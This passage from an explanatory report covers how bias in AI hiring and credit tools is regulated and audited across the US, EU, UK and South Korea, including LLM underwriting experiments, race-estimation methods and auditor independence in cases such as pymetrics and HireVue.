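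It is safer to use the language model only to extract facts from the documents, and to use a conventional scorecard to make the decision. The reasons then come from the score. They can still be false if the model misreads a bank statement and records a missed payment that never happened, but the notice will mention the missed payment and the applicant can object. Omissions are harder to catch. If a summary leaves out an applicant's second job, an underwriter who relies on it may sincerely write "income insufficient", and the applicant can't tell that the underwriter saw only one job.

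### Model validation at banks

Banks must also satisfy their supervisors. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions from a wrong or misused model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge," which means that informed people with no stake in the model should look for its weaknesses and have enough influence to get them fixed.

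The guidance expected banks to have their models validated by people who neither built nor used them. Validation consisted of evaluating a model's theory and data, monitoring it continually, and comparing its predictions with what happened, such as predicted loan defaults with actual ones. Banks were also expected to keep an inventory of their models and to document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it was likely to fail. The same expectations applied to models bought from vendors.

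Language models fit the scheme badly because a bank can't examine the training data of a model it rents, and nobody can yet fully explain why such a model makes a particular recommendation. Testing a model on old loans can also make it look better at predicting defaults than it will be on new loans, because its training data may include what happened after the old loans were made. For example, the training data of a model trained in 2025 covers the pandemic and may include news that a company that applied for a loan in 2019 later went bankrupt. To avoid this, a bank can test on loans made after the model's training data ends, but it then has to wait to learn which borrowers repay.

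The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version keeps validation, monitoring and documentation as principles, but the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bulletin also says that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC withdrew its 1997 advice to examiners on credit scoring models in the same bulletin.

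If a bank uses a language model to read documents and a statistical scorecard to decide, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model, even though the scorecard is easier to check. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance at banks. Examiners can therefore ask about these tools, but banks have no agreed standard for a sufficient answer. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. Until they publish something more definite, a bank could reasonably apply the 2011 principles to its language models, since the reasons for those principles haven't changed.

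Even a thorough validation is a poor substitute for a bias audit.

| | Bank model validation | Outside bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Staff or consultants who neither built nor use the model | An auditor with no part in building, selling or using it |
| Who sees it | Managers, directors and bank examiners | The client, and the public where a law requires publication |
| What it tests | Whether the model is sound and predicts repayment | Whether results differ between protected groups |
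| What it can miss | A large gap between groups in an accurate model | A model that predicts nothing |

Banks often check for group differences too, but usually in a separate compliance department, which may use different data and a different version of the model. The banking agencies' guidance does not directly cover online lenders that are not banks, such as Earnest. A lawsuit or a state investigation may be the first outside examination of their models. Federal examiners have also become less likely to look for group differences. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

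### Experiments with language models as underwriters

The best-known test of a language model in lending is now mostly of historical interest. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and three co-authors made 6,000 files from 1,000 real 2022 mortgage applications by varying the applicant's race and credit score. They then asked language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. GPT-4 Turbo recommended refusing black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than white applicants with otherwise identical files. A black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same rate.

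The 120-point figure is large for a scale that runs from 300 to 850, partly because the credit score had little effect on approvals. If 10 more points of credit score raise the chance of approval by one percentage point, a gap of six percentage points in approval rates equals 60 credit-score points. If they raise it by only half a percentage point, the same gap equals 120. Researchers who want to compare models should therefore also report the gap in approval rates.

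Bowen and his co-authors then added an instruction to make unbiased decisions. The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates shrank by about 60%. This is encouraging because the instruction is easy to add, but it addresses only a model's direct response to race. As with the résumés in the Eightfold data, an instruction can't change differences between groups in the files, such as income, savings and debts.

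*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), by Thomas Cook and Sophia Kazinnik, also found that race affected language models' credit decisions, so the 2024 result was not unique to one experiment. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much more capable ones, so neither study shows how a lender's current model behaves. But a lender can easily repeat the test with its own prompt whenever the vendor updates the model.

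ECOA gives lenders an unusual reason to test their own compliance. Under a privilege Congress added in 1996, regulators and plaintiffs generally can't obtain the results of a lender's self-test to prove a violation if the lender corrects what it finds. Regulation B limits the privilege to tests that create new information, which would arguably include running altered applications through a model. It excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, so the usual kind of bias audit would not qualify. A lender should get legal advice before relying on the privilege, since it dates from a time when testers were people who visited branches.

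### Estimating race from a surname and an address

A lender has to know its applicants' race to compare approval rates by race, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask. Mortgage lenders, however, must record race, ethnicity and sex for federal monitoring, and a lender may collect the information for a self-test. Congress also ordered data collection on small-business loans, but the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* reports that a rule of 1 May 2026 narrowed that requirement and dropped the data on prices and reasons for refusal. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, lenders usually estimate applicants' race.

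The usual method has the cumbersome name Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname identify themselves, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are black and half are white. The applicant lives in an area that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's black residents and one in 40,000 of its white residents. A black person is four times as likely as a white person to live there, so the estimated probability that the applicant is black rises from 50% to 80%. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

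These estimates can be fairly accurate on average and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a lender. If a lender approves 60% of 1,000 black applicants and 80% of 1,000 white applicants, its true impact ratio is 0.75. If the method assigns 200 people from each group to the other, and the errors are random, the measured approval rates are 64% and 76%, and the ratio rises to 0.84. The lender then appears to meet the four-fifths rule when it doesn't.

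But the errors are unlikely to be random, because addresses also reflect wealth. Black applicants misclassified as white tend to live in mostly white and often richer areas, and the lender may approve 90% of them. White applicants misclassified as black may live in poorer areas, and the lender may approve only 50% of them. With the same number of mistakes, the measured approval rates are then 52% for black applicants and 88% for white applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.59, which makes the gap look far worse than it is.

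Lenders have disputed such estimates for years. The CFPB relied on them in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which ended in a $98 million settlement, and the industry complained that the method exaggerated the harm. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, showed mathematically that assigning each person to the most likely group can bias the measured gap in either direction. Using the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant above counts as 80% black and 20% white, avoids some of that error, but not the part that arises because wealth affects both an applicant's address and the lender's decision.

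A lender that also makes mortgages can measure the problem by comparing the gap it calculates from its mortgage applicants' estimated race with the gap it calculates from the race they reported. Mortgage applicants are richer than most personal loan applicants, so the correction won't transfer exactly, but the comparison would show whether the estimates tend to hide a gap or inflate it. Some supporters of the CFPB's rule asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may still use such estimates, because lenders will still be responsible for unequal results under other laws.

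## Requirements in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea

The European Union regulates hiring tools and credit scoring in one statute, the Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and classes most of them as "high-risk". Providers' and deployers' duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The act requires vendors to look for bias but lets them certify their own systems. The United Kingdom and South Korea don't generally require an independent bias audit either.

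### Which tools are high-risk

An annex to the act lists the high-risk uses. In employment, they include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In credit, they include evaluating people's creditworthiness and assigning credit scores, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. Whether a tool is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. The provider is whoever develops the tool, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

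The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the employment entry broadly. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking, because a human reviewer doesn't change the tool's purpose. Human oversight is one of the EU duties and doesn't exempt anyone from the others, whereas in California an employer can avoid some duties by showing that a person really reviews the cases.

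The credit entry has more gaps. Under the draft, it covers ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limits, but not premium credit cards, holiday loans or loans to companies. It also excludes tools that only set prices, but a tool that assesses the borrower and sets the price in a single process is high-risk. A language model that recommends both whether to approve a mortgage and at what rate, as in the experiment by Bowen and his co-authors, would therefore be covered.

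### The exemption, and why profiling defeats it

A provider can exempt a listed tool that doesn't materially influence decisions. To qualify, the tool must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. The provider decides this itself but must document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

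Under the Commission's draft, software can qualify if it schedules interviews, checks an official register to confirm a lawyer's bar membership, or organises the contents of résumés in a database that recruiters search.

The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or economic situation. A tool that scores a résumé for fit with a job does this, and so does a model that grades a borrower. The résumé tool still evaluates the candidate when a recruiter makes the final choice, though a vendor might then call its score "preparatory". The rule is sensible, since many applicants get no further than this step.

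Summaries written by language models are harder to classify. The Commission suggests that software displaying an unaltered employment history may fall outside the entry, but includes software that produces "competence profiles that condition shortlisting". A vendor has a good case for exemption if the summary only copies out dates and job titles, but a summary that describes a candidate as having "limited leadership experience" contains an evaluation. A vendor also can't divide a screener into modules and exempt each one, because the draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

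### What the provider must examine and document

The provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the tool.

A vendor that rents a language model trained by another company can hardly examine the training text. If a tool's development involves no model training, the act applies its data rules only to the test data, and a vendor that has only written a prompt may argue that its product qualifies. The argument is doubtful, because someone did train the underlying model. Even if it succeeded, the vendor would still need test cases that resemble real applicants.

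The technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the tool, including how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts, and give the tool's accuracy for specific groups. The instructions for use must give deployers the accuracy figures and, where appropriate, the tool's performance for particular groups. These figures aren't selection rates. If past recruiters interviewed a smaller share of women than men, a tool that predicts their choices could be equally accurate for both sexes and still pass a smaller share of women. The act sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't prescribe a measure of discrimination.

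Providers must also design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and override or stop it.

### Providers certify themselves

Before selling a high-risk tool, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For hiring and credit tools, it normally does this alone. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool.

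Under the EU AI Act, outside assessors called notified bodies mostly deal with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the annex that lists hiring and credit, they currently have a role only for biometric systems. A provider can hire an independent auditor, but the act doesn't generally require it to.

National authorities can demand the documentation later, and equality bodies, which help enforce discrimination law, can get it through them. An authority might then discover that a vendor had tested badly, but perhaps years after employers began using the tool. EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reproduction of the amended text, gives the maximum fine for most breaches by companies as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

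### Late standards and older tools

Much depends on harmonised standards, the technical documents that will explain how to comply. A provider that follows them gets a legal presumption that it has met the requirements they cover. Without a standard, one vendor's examination for bias might compare thousands of real applicants by sex, age and ethnic origin, while another's might test only twenty invented résumés.

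The standards are behind schedule, which was one of the main reasons for the postponement to December 2027. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was still pressing for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's classification guidelines are also not yet final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The guidelines won't bind courts. The Commission is also preparing guidance on the duties themselves and on how companies in a supply chain share them.

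If a tool was on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor could launch a screener in November 2027 and sell the same version for years without meeting the duties. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exception may not protect language model products for long, because their suppliers retire old models. A replacement can widen the gaps between groups, as it did in the Eightfold data, so it should probably count as a significant change, although the Omnibus is unclear on this.

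### What the employer or bank must do

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool, report serious incidents, keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. An employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk tool in the workplace. A person adversely affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

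Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. For most of the listed high-risk tools, the duty covers public bodies and private organisations that use the tools to provide public services. It also covers deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank must assess its credit model, and a city government must assess its résumé screener, but an ordinary private employer can use the same screener without an assessment.

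The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the tool
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer then notifies the national authority of the results. A bank could fill in every part without calculating any group's approval rate, though it would struggle to describe the risk of discrimination convincingly.

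The Omnibus lets deployers refer to, or copy from, an existing data protection assessment where it already meets part of the duty. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that deployers could use this as a shortcut and assess only data protection risks. The worry is reasonable, because a data protection assessment may discuss at length who can see an applicant's bank statements but hardly mention which applicants are refused.

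### A screener built on a general-purpose model

If a software company rents a general-purpose language model, writes a screening prompt and sells the product under its own name to a hotel chain, the software company is the provider of the screener and the hotel chain is the deployer. The model's developer has separate duties for the model itself and must also agree in writing to give the software company the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule.

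If the hotel chain builds the screener itself, it is both provider and deployer, and must do its own conformity assessment. It can also become the provider of a high-risk tool it bought by putting its own name on the tool or substantially modifying it. Switching to a different language model is probably a substantial modification unless the vendor had planned for it, while editing the hiring criteria probably isn't if the vendor's assessment allowed for it.

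The case is harder when a recruiter at the hotel chain pastes forty résumés into an ordinary chatbot. A company becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a general product so that the product becomes high-risk. Whether the recruiter has changed the chatbot's purpose depends on how the developer presents it. Under the European Commission's draft, hiring is already one of the chatbot's purposes if the developer markets it for nearly every use and doesn't consistently exclude hiring. The developer would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the hotel chain would be only a deployer. Excluding hiring in the terms of service wouldn't change this if the developer advertised the chatbot to recruiters.

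If the developer clearly excludes hiring everywhere, the hotel chain becomes the provider and may get little help from the developer. The Omnibus generally requires the original provider to share documentation, known limitations and technical access with the new one, but not if the original provider clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. Developers therefore have a good reason to write such exclusions, which a recruiter in a hurry has probably not read.

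### Using sensitive data to find bias

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other traits. A company that obeys this rule may be unable to tell whether its tool rejects one ethnic group more often than another. Sex and age aren't on the list, so companies can compare results by those traits under the ordinary data protection rules.

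The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows companies, as an exception, to process the sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An earlier version of the rule covered only providers of high-risk tools. The new article also covers deployers and the makers of other AI systems, and companies can use it now rather than in December 2027. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended limiting such processing to what is strictly necessary and keeping its scope clear. The final text requires strict necessity.

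A company must show that it could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must secure the data, restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting the data could make it hard to check later whether the correction had lasted.

Another condition forbids the company from sending the data to "other parties" or giving them access to it. This complicates an independent audit, because an outside auditor who needs each applicant's ethnic origin is arguably another party. A cautious company could run the auditor's code on its own computers and share only the totals for each group, but the auditor would then be less able to check the underlying records.

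Article 4a doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias or applicants to disclose anything, so an employer that has never asked about ethnic origin will still have no data on it to analyse.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Data protection law already gives applicants some rights. Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble's examples include automatic refusal of online credit applications and recruiting without human intervention. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

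In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency could avoid explaining its score, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made.

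Although that case concerned credit, its reasoning also seems to apply to a hiring vendor whose low scores lead employers to reject applications unread. It resembles Judge Lin's theory in *Mobley* that a vendor can be responsible when employers delegate part of their decision to it.

In February 2025 the Court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. A language model's own account of its reasons might not meet this requirement, so a company would do better to change facts in the file and run the model again, as a US lender can. But neither judgment requires a company to compare results between groups.

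### The United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited several vendors of AI recruitment tools with their consent and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected traits. Others inferred candidates' sex or ethnicity from their names, and the ICO warned that these inferences weren't accurate enough to monitor bias. Some vendors collected far more personal information than they needed. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the vendors accepted nearly all of them.

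These audits show that a regulator can find serious problems by examining vendors directly, without waiting for complaints. However, they were data protection audits, and applicants can't look up each tool's selection rates as they can in a New York bias audit. They also predate most current language model products.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations may now, in more circumstances, make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer can therefore reject an applicant automatically and involve a person only if the applicant asks.

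The UK government's 2024 guidance, *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, recommends impact assessments, bias audits and performance testing, but employers don't have to follow it. The ICO's questions for buyers of recruitment tools are more closely tied to legal duties, and cover whether the buyer has completed a data protection impact assessment and how the vendor has reduced bias. The Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, unless the employer can justify the practice.

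Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and that the vendor's commercial secrecy didn't excuse the breach. The court didn't require a New York-style audit, but a council that bought a résumé screener on the vendor's assurances alone would have difficulty showing that it had met the duty.

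### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, which include hiring and loan screening. Companies that develop AI or offer AI-based products or services must check whether their system is high-impact and tell users in advance if it is.

For high-impact systems, they must also plan how to manage risks, protect users and provide human supervision. As far as technically feasible, they must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and to outline the training data. They must document these measures. The act requires them only to "endeavour" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but public bodies must give priority to products that have undergone such an assessment.

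The act doesn't require an independent bias audit or the publication of selection rates. Its maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Korean civil society groups have objected that a company that only uses a purchased tool may count as a "user" without these duties. On that reading, only the vendor would have to manage the risks, even when an employer uses the tool to reject applicants. Since 2024, Korea's privacy law has let people seek an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, refuse them.

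### Compared with an audit mandate

| | New York City | EU, from December 2027 | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bias audit | Yearly for covered hiring tools | Not generally required | Not generally required | Not required |
| Main check before use | Auditor compares groups | Provider certifies the tool | Data protection assessment for high-risk processing | Company plans for and manages risks |
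| Group results | Published | In the provider's file, partly shared with deployers | No general duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| Credit decisions | Outside this law | Covered | Covered by data protection and equality law | Covered |

The EU's rules are much broader than New York's. A provider must address accuracy, data quality and human oversight as well as bias, and must consider age and disability when it examines the risk of discrimination. A tool that scores people at random could pass a bias audit, but its inaccuracy would count against it under the EU's rules.

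New York's advantage is that it makes audit results public, which exposed the auditors who had used random scores. If a European vendor did the same in its internal tests, applicants and researchers would probably never find out unless an authority investigated. The EU could keep its broader requirements and also require an independent check and public results by group. Until it does, a European employer that wants either will have to ask for it in its vendor contract.

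## Choosing an auditor and fixing the scope of the audit

An employer or a bank can buy an independent bias audit even where no law requires one. It may not get much for its money, because an "audit" can be anything from reading the vendor's documents and interviewing its staff to running thousands of applications through the tool. The buyer therefore has to specify the work in the contract, before anyone has seen a result.

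### Internal, hired and outside auditors

An internal auditor works for the company that built or uses the tool, and can read the prompts and logs, ask an engineer what a field means, and perhaps get a fault fixed the same week. Amazon's own staff discovered that its résumé model discriminated against women, and the company abandoned it. Amazon didn't announce this, and according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the public learned of it a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

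A hired external auditor sees what the contract allows and usually hopes to be hired again. Fully outside auditors, such as journalists and academics, test a tool without the company's permission and can publish what they like. They have made some of the best-known findings of bias. ProPublica, for example, showed that software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. But outsiders often lack access to the system and may face legal threats for testing it. They are also unlikely to see a prompt that an employer wrote for its own recruiters.

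The usual labels for these audits are unreliable because their definitions vary. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also uses the term for ostensibly independent auditors hired by the company. A vendor that hired its auditor can therefore advertise a "third-party audit" under the second definition but not the first. It is more useful to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication.

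Defenders of internal audits reply that insiders know the system better and can act sooner. That is a good reason to have insiders look for problems throughout development, since an outsider may need weeks just to understand the data. But it doesn't justify relying on their word, because an applicant or a judge can't tell whether an internal team found nothing or had to keep quiet about what it found.

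### When the audited company pays

An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where such plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a technical agency repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

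At plants that still chose and paid their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 80%, and the plants under it then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. But the old system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Gujarat certified its auditors, made them recertify every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Auditors still often filed false reports, which is a reason to doubt that accreditation alone would make bias audits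 reliable. According to 3ie's *Truth telling third party audits and response*, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in 2015.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but Raji and colleagues collect similar findings from other sectors. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and factory inspectors are more lenient at sites they have inspected before. Financial auditors who expect to sell a client other services tend to do worse audits, although a study of expert reports on company takeovers found no such effect. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls it a serious conflict of interest for a firm to both audit AI systems and work as a consultant.

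The company can also influence what the public hears. In 2021 the hiring software vendor HireVue announced that its auditor, ORCAA, had found that the company's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that the audit covered one test for early-career candidates and did not examine the code or the training data. HireVue replied that its press release had specified the limited scope and that anyone could get the report. But readers first had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they couldn't freely quote the report to correct the publicity.

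### Remedies, and which ones an employer can copy

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. They also propose an oversight board, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, that could discipline auditors and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. In their survey of other industries, every third-party scheme that let the audited company choose and pay a private auditor at least required accreditation. New York City bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it lets those companies choose and pay an unaccredited auditor.

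Fixed standards would let buyers compare audits and might stop a review of documents from being passed off as an audit. They can also require the wrong measure, as New York's do by prescribing a calculation that leaves out age. Compulsory publication exposes bad audits only if companies comply.

An employer can copy much of this without waiting for a law. Someone outside the department that wants the tool can choose the auditor. The employer can pay the whole fee before seeing any results, bar the auditor from doing other work for the employer or the vendor, and hire a second analyst to repeat part of the calculation. Checking a bias audit is much easier than checking an old pollution reading, if the employer has kept the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing the most advanced AI developers, adds that lead auditors should hold no shares in the audited company.

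A very low price can also be a sign that an audit will not be thorough. In Gujarat, plants that chose their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper set of measurements usually cost. An employer that receives a very low quote should ask how many hours the auditor will spend and on what tasks.

### Auditor standards in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing company, told The Markup that there were only about 10 to 20 reputable firms in the field. By July 2025 hundreds of UK firms, many of them AI developers themselves, offered some kind of AI assurance, according to BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, but it sells certification and so benefits from such concerns.

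BSI was announcing ISO/IEC 42006, a new international standard for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers a company's AI management system, which is its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Canada's accreditation body used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certifier, according to IAF (2025), an international association of accreditation bodies. BSI received the first UK accreditation in January 2026 and also had US and Dutch accreditation by March (BSI, 2026). In August 2026, the training and certification company PECB (2026) announced the first UK accreditation for certifying individual auditors under ISO/IEC 42001.

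This is progress, but none of these schemes accredits anyone to do bias audits. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a vendor has procedures for managing AI. Certification doesn't test selection rates, so a certified vendor could still sell a screener with an impact ratio of 0.6. Buyers have to judge an auditor's competence themselves, and could start by requesting a past report and asking whether the auditor has ever failed a tool.

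### What researchers checked at pymetrics

The audit of pymetrics, which sells game-based hiring tests, was far more thorough than HireVue's. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's screening tool in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the work and gave the researchers access to its code.

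pymetrics claimed that it released a model only if the model satisfied the four-fifths rule in tests before launch. It ran those tests on what it called a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex. The researchers examined whether the company's process did what it claimed. They read the code for seven models built for clients, five of which pymetrics had picked at random from recent work, but they had the underlying data for only one.

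The researchers confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for men, women and five racial groups, and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They then tried to get a biased model past the tests by supplying manipulated data about a client's employees, and failed. Missing game results were more common in some groups than in others, but the way pymetrics filled the gaps had no substantive effect on the impact ratios. The software did not prevent an employee from skipping the bias test and releasing a model. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the researchers considered reasonable protection.

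The researchers did not check whether the games measured useful abilities or predicted job performance. They agreed beforehand not to question pymetrics's use of the four-fifths rule and not to examine groups defined by race and sex together. They also left out the yearly checks on models already in use, and their conclusions did not cover models pymetrics had customised for particular clients. They couldn't establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for any given job, although pymetrics gave them some reassuring data.

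In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the four Northeastern researchers concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to those limits. Suppose a salesperson then tells an employer that independent researchers confirmed that the company's models comply with the four-fifths rule. That is close to what the researchers wrote, but the employer will probably take it to mean that its own applicants from different groups will pass at similar rates, which nobody had tested. If the salesperson shortens the claim to "independently audited for fairness", it no longer mentions the four-fifths rule, and a manager may assume that someone also checked whether the games work.

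When Bommasani and colleagues later examined real applicants' results separately for each position, they found adverse impact against black applicants in about one in ten positions. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that buyers tend to take the word "audited" at face value.

### The dispute over the researchers' independence

Four of the study's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. In an open letter, many researchers criticised the company for marketing the paper as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" when it had funded the paper and its employees had co-written it. Raji and colleagues object that pymetrics helped frame the questions. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity offers a course for AI auditors, told HR Brew that without agreed standards such reports weren't audits.

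The researchers had anticipated some of this. pymetrics paid the university in full, through a grant, before the researchers delivered their findings. They kept their tests secret from the company and could publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix a problem. The company could comment on drafts but not veto them. The contract, the budget and the lead auditor's promise not to work for a competitor are public on the page *Algorithm Audits*. According to the study, pymetrics staff contributed background and discussion but did not alter the methods or results. The Northeastern researchers wrote their separate report without the company's staff, though at the company's request they removed a section on how pymetrics trained its models.

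These safeguards are a good answer to the suspicion that pymetrics bought a favourable result, but a weaker one to Raji and colleagues' objection, because even an honest auditor may be answering a question that the client helped choose. The researchers stated the audit's limits clearly and had reasons for them, such as their lack of expertise in psychological testing. To find out whether the tool would treat its own applicants equally, an employer would have had to commission a different audit.

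### What the contract has to fix

| Term | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, full prompt, settings, threshold, and what recruiters do with the output |
| Population and roles | Which jobs, places and dates the audit covers, and whether it includes applications that failed to upload |
| Groups | Which traits and combinations the auditor will compare, and how to treat very small groups |
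| Data | Real applications or invented ones, their source, and how to treat applicants of unknown race or sex |
| Measures and limits | Each calculation, and the results that count as a failure |
| Access | Inputs, outputs and logs, and the right to run new cases |
| Publication | What becomes public and when, who has the final say, and how the company may quote the report |
| A bad result | Who hears about it, whether use stops, and who pays for repairs and another test |

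The auditor and the client should agree on the measures and limits before either sees the results. Suppose the impact ratio is 0.88 when the tool passes half of the applicants and 0.74 when it passes the top tenth. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could publish the 0.88 figure, and it would be accurate. If the contract specifies the employer's real cutoff, the auditor has to report 0.74.

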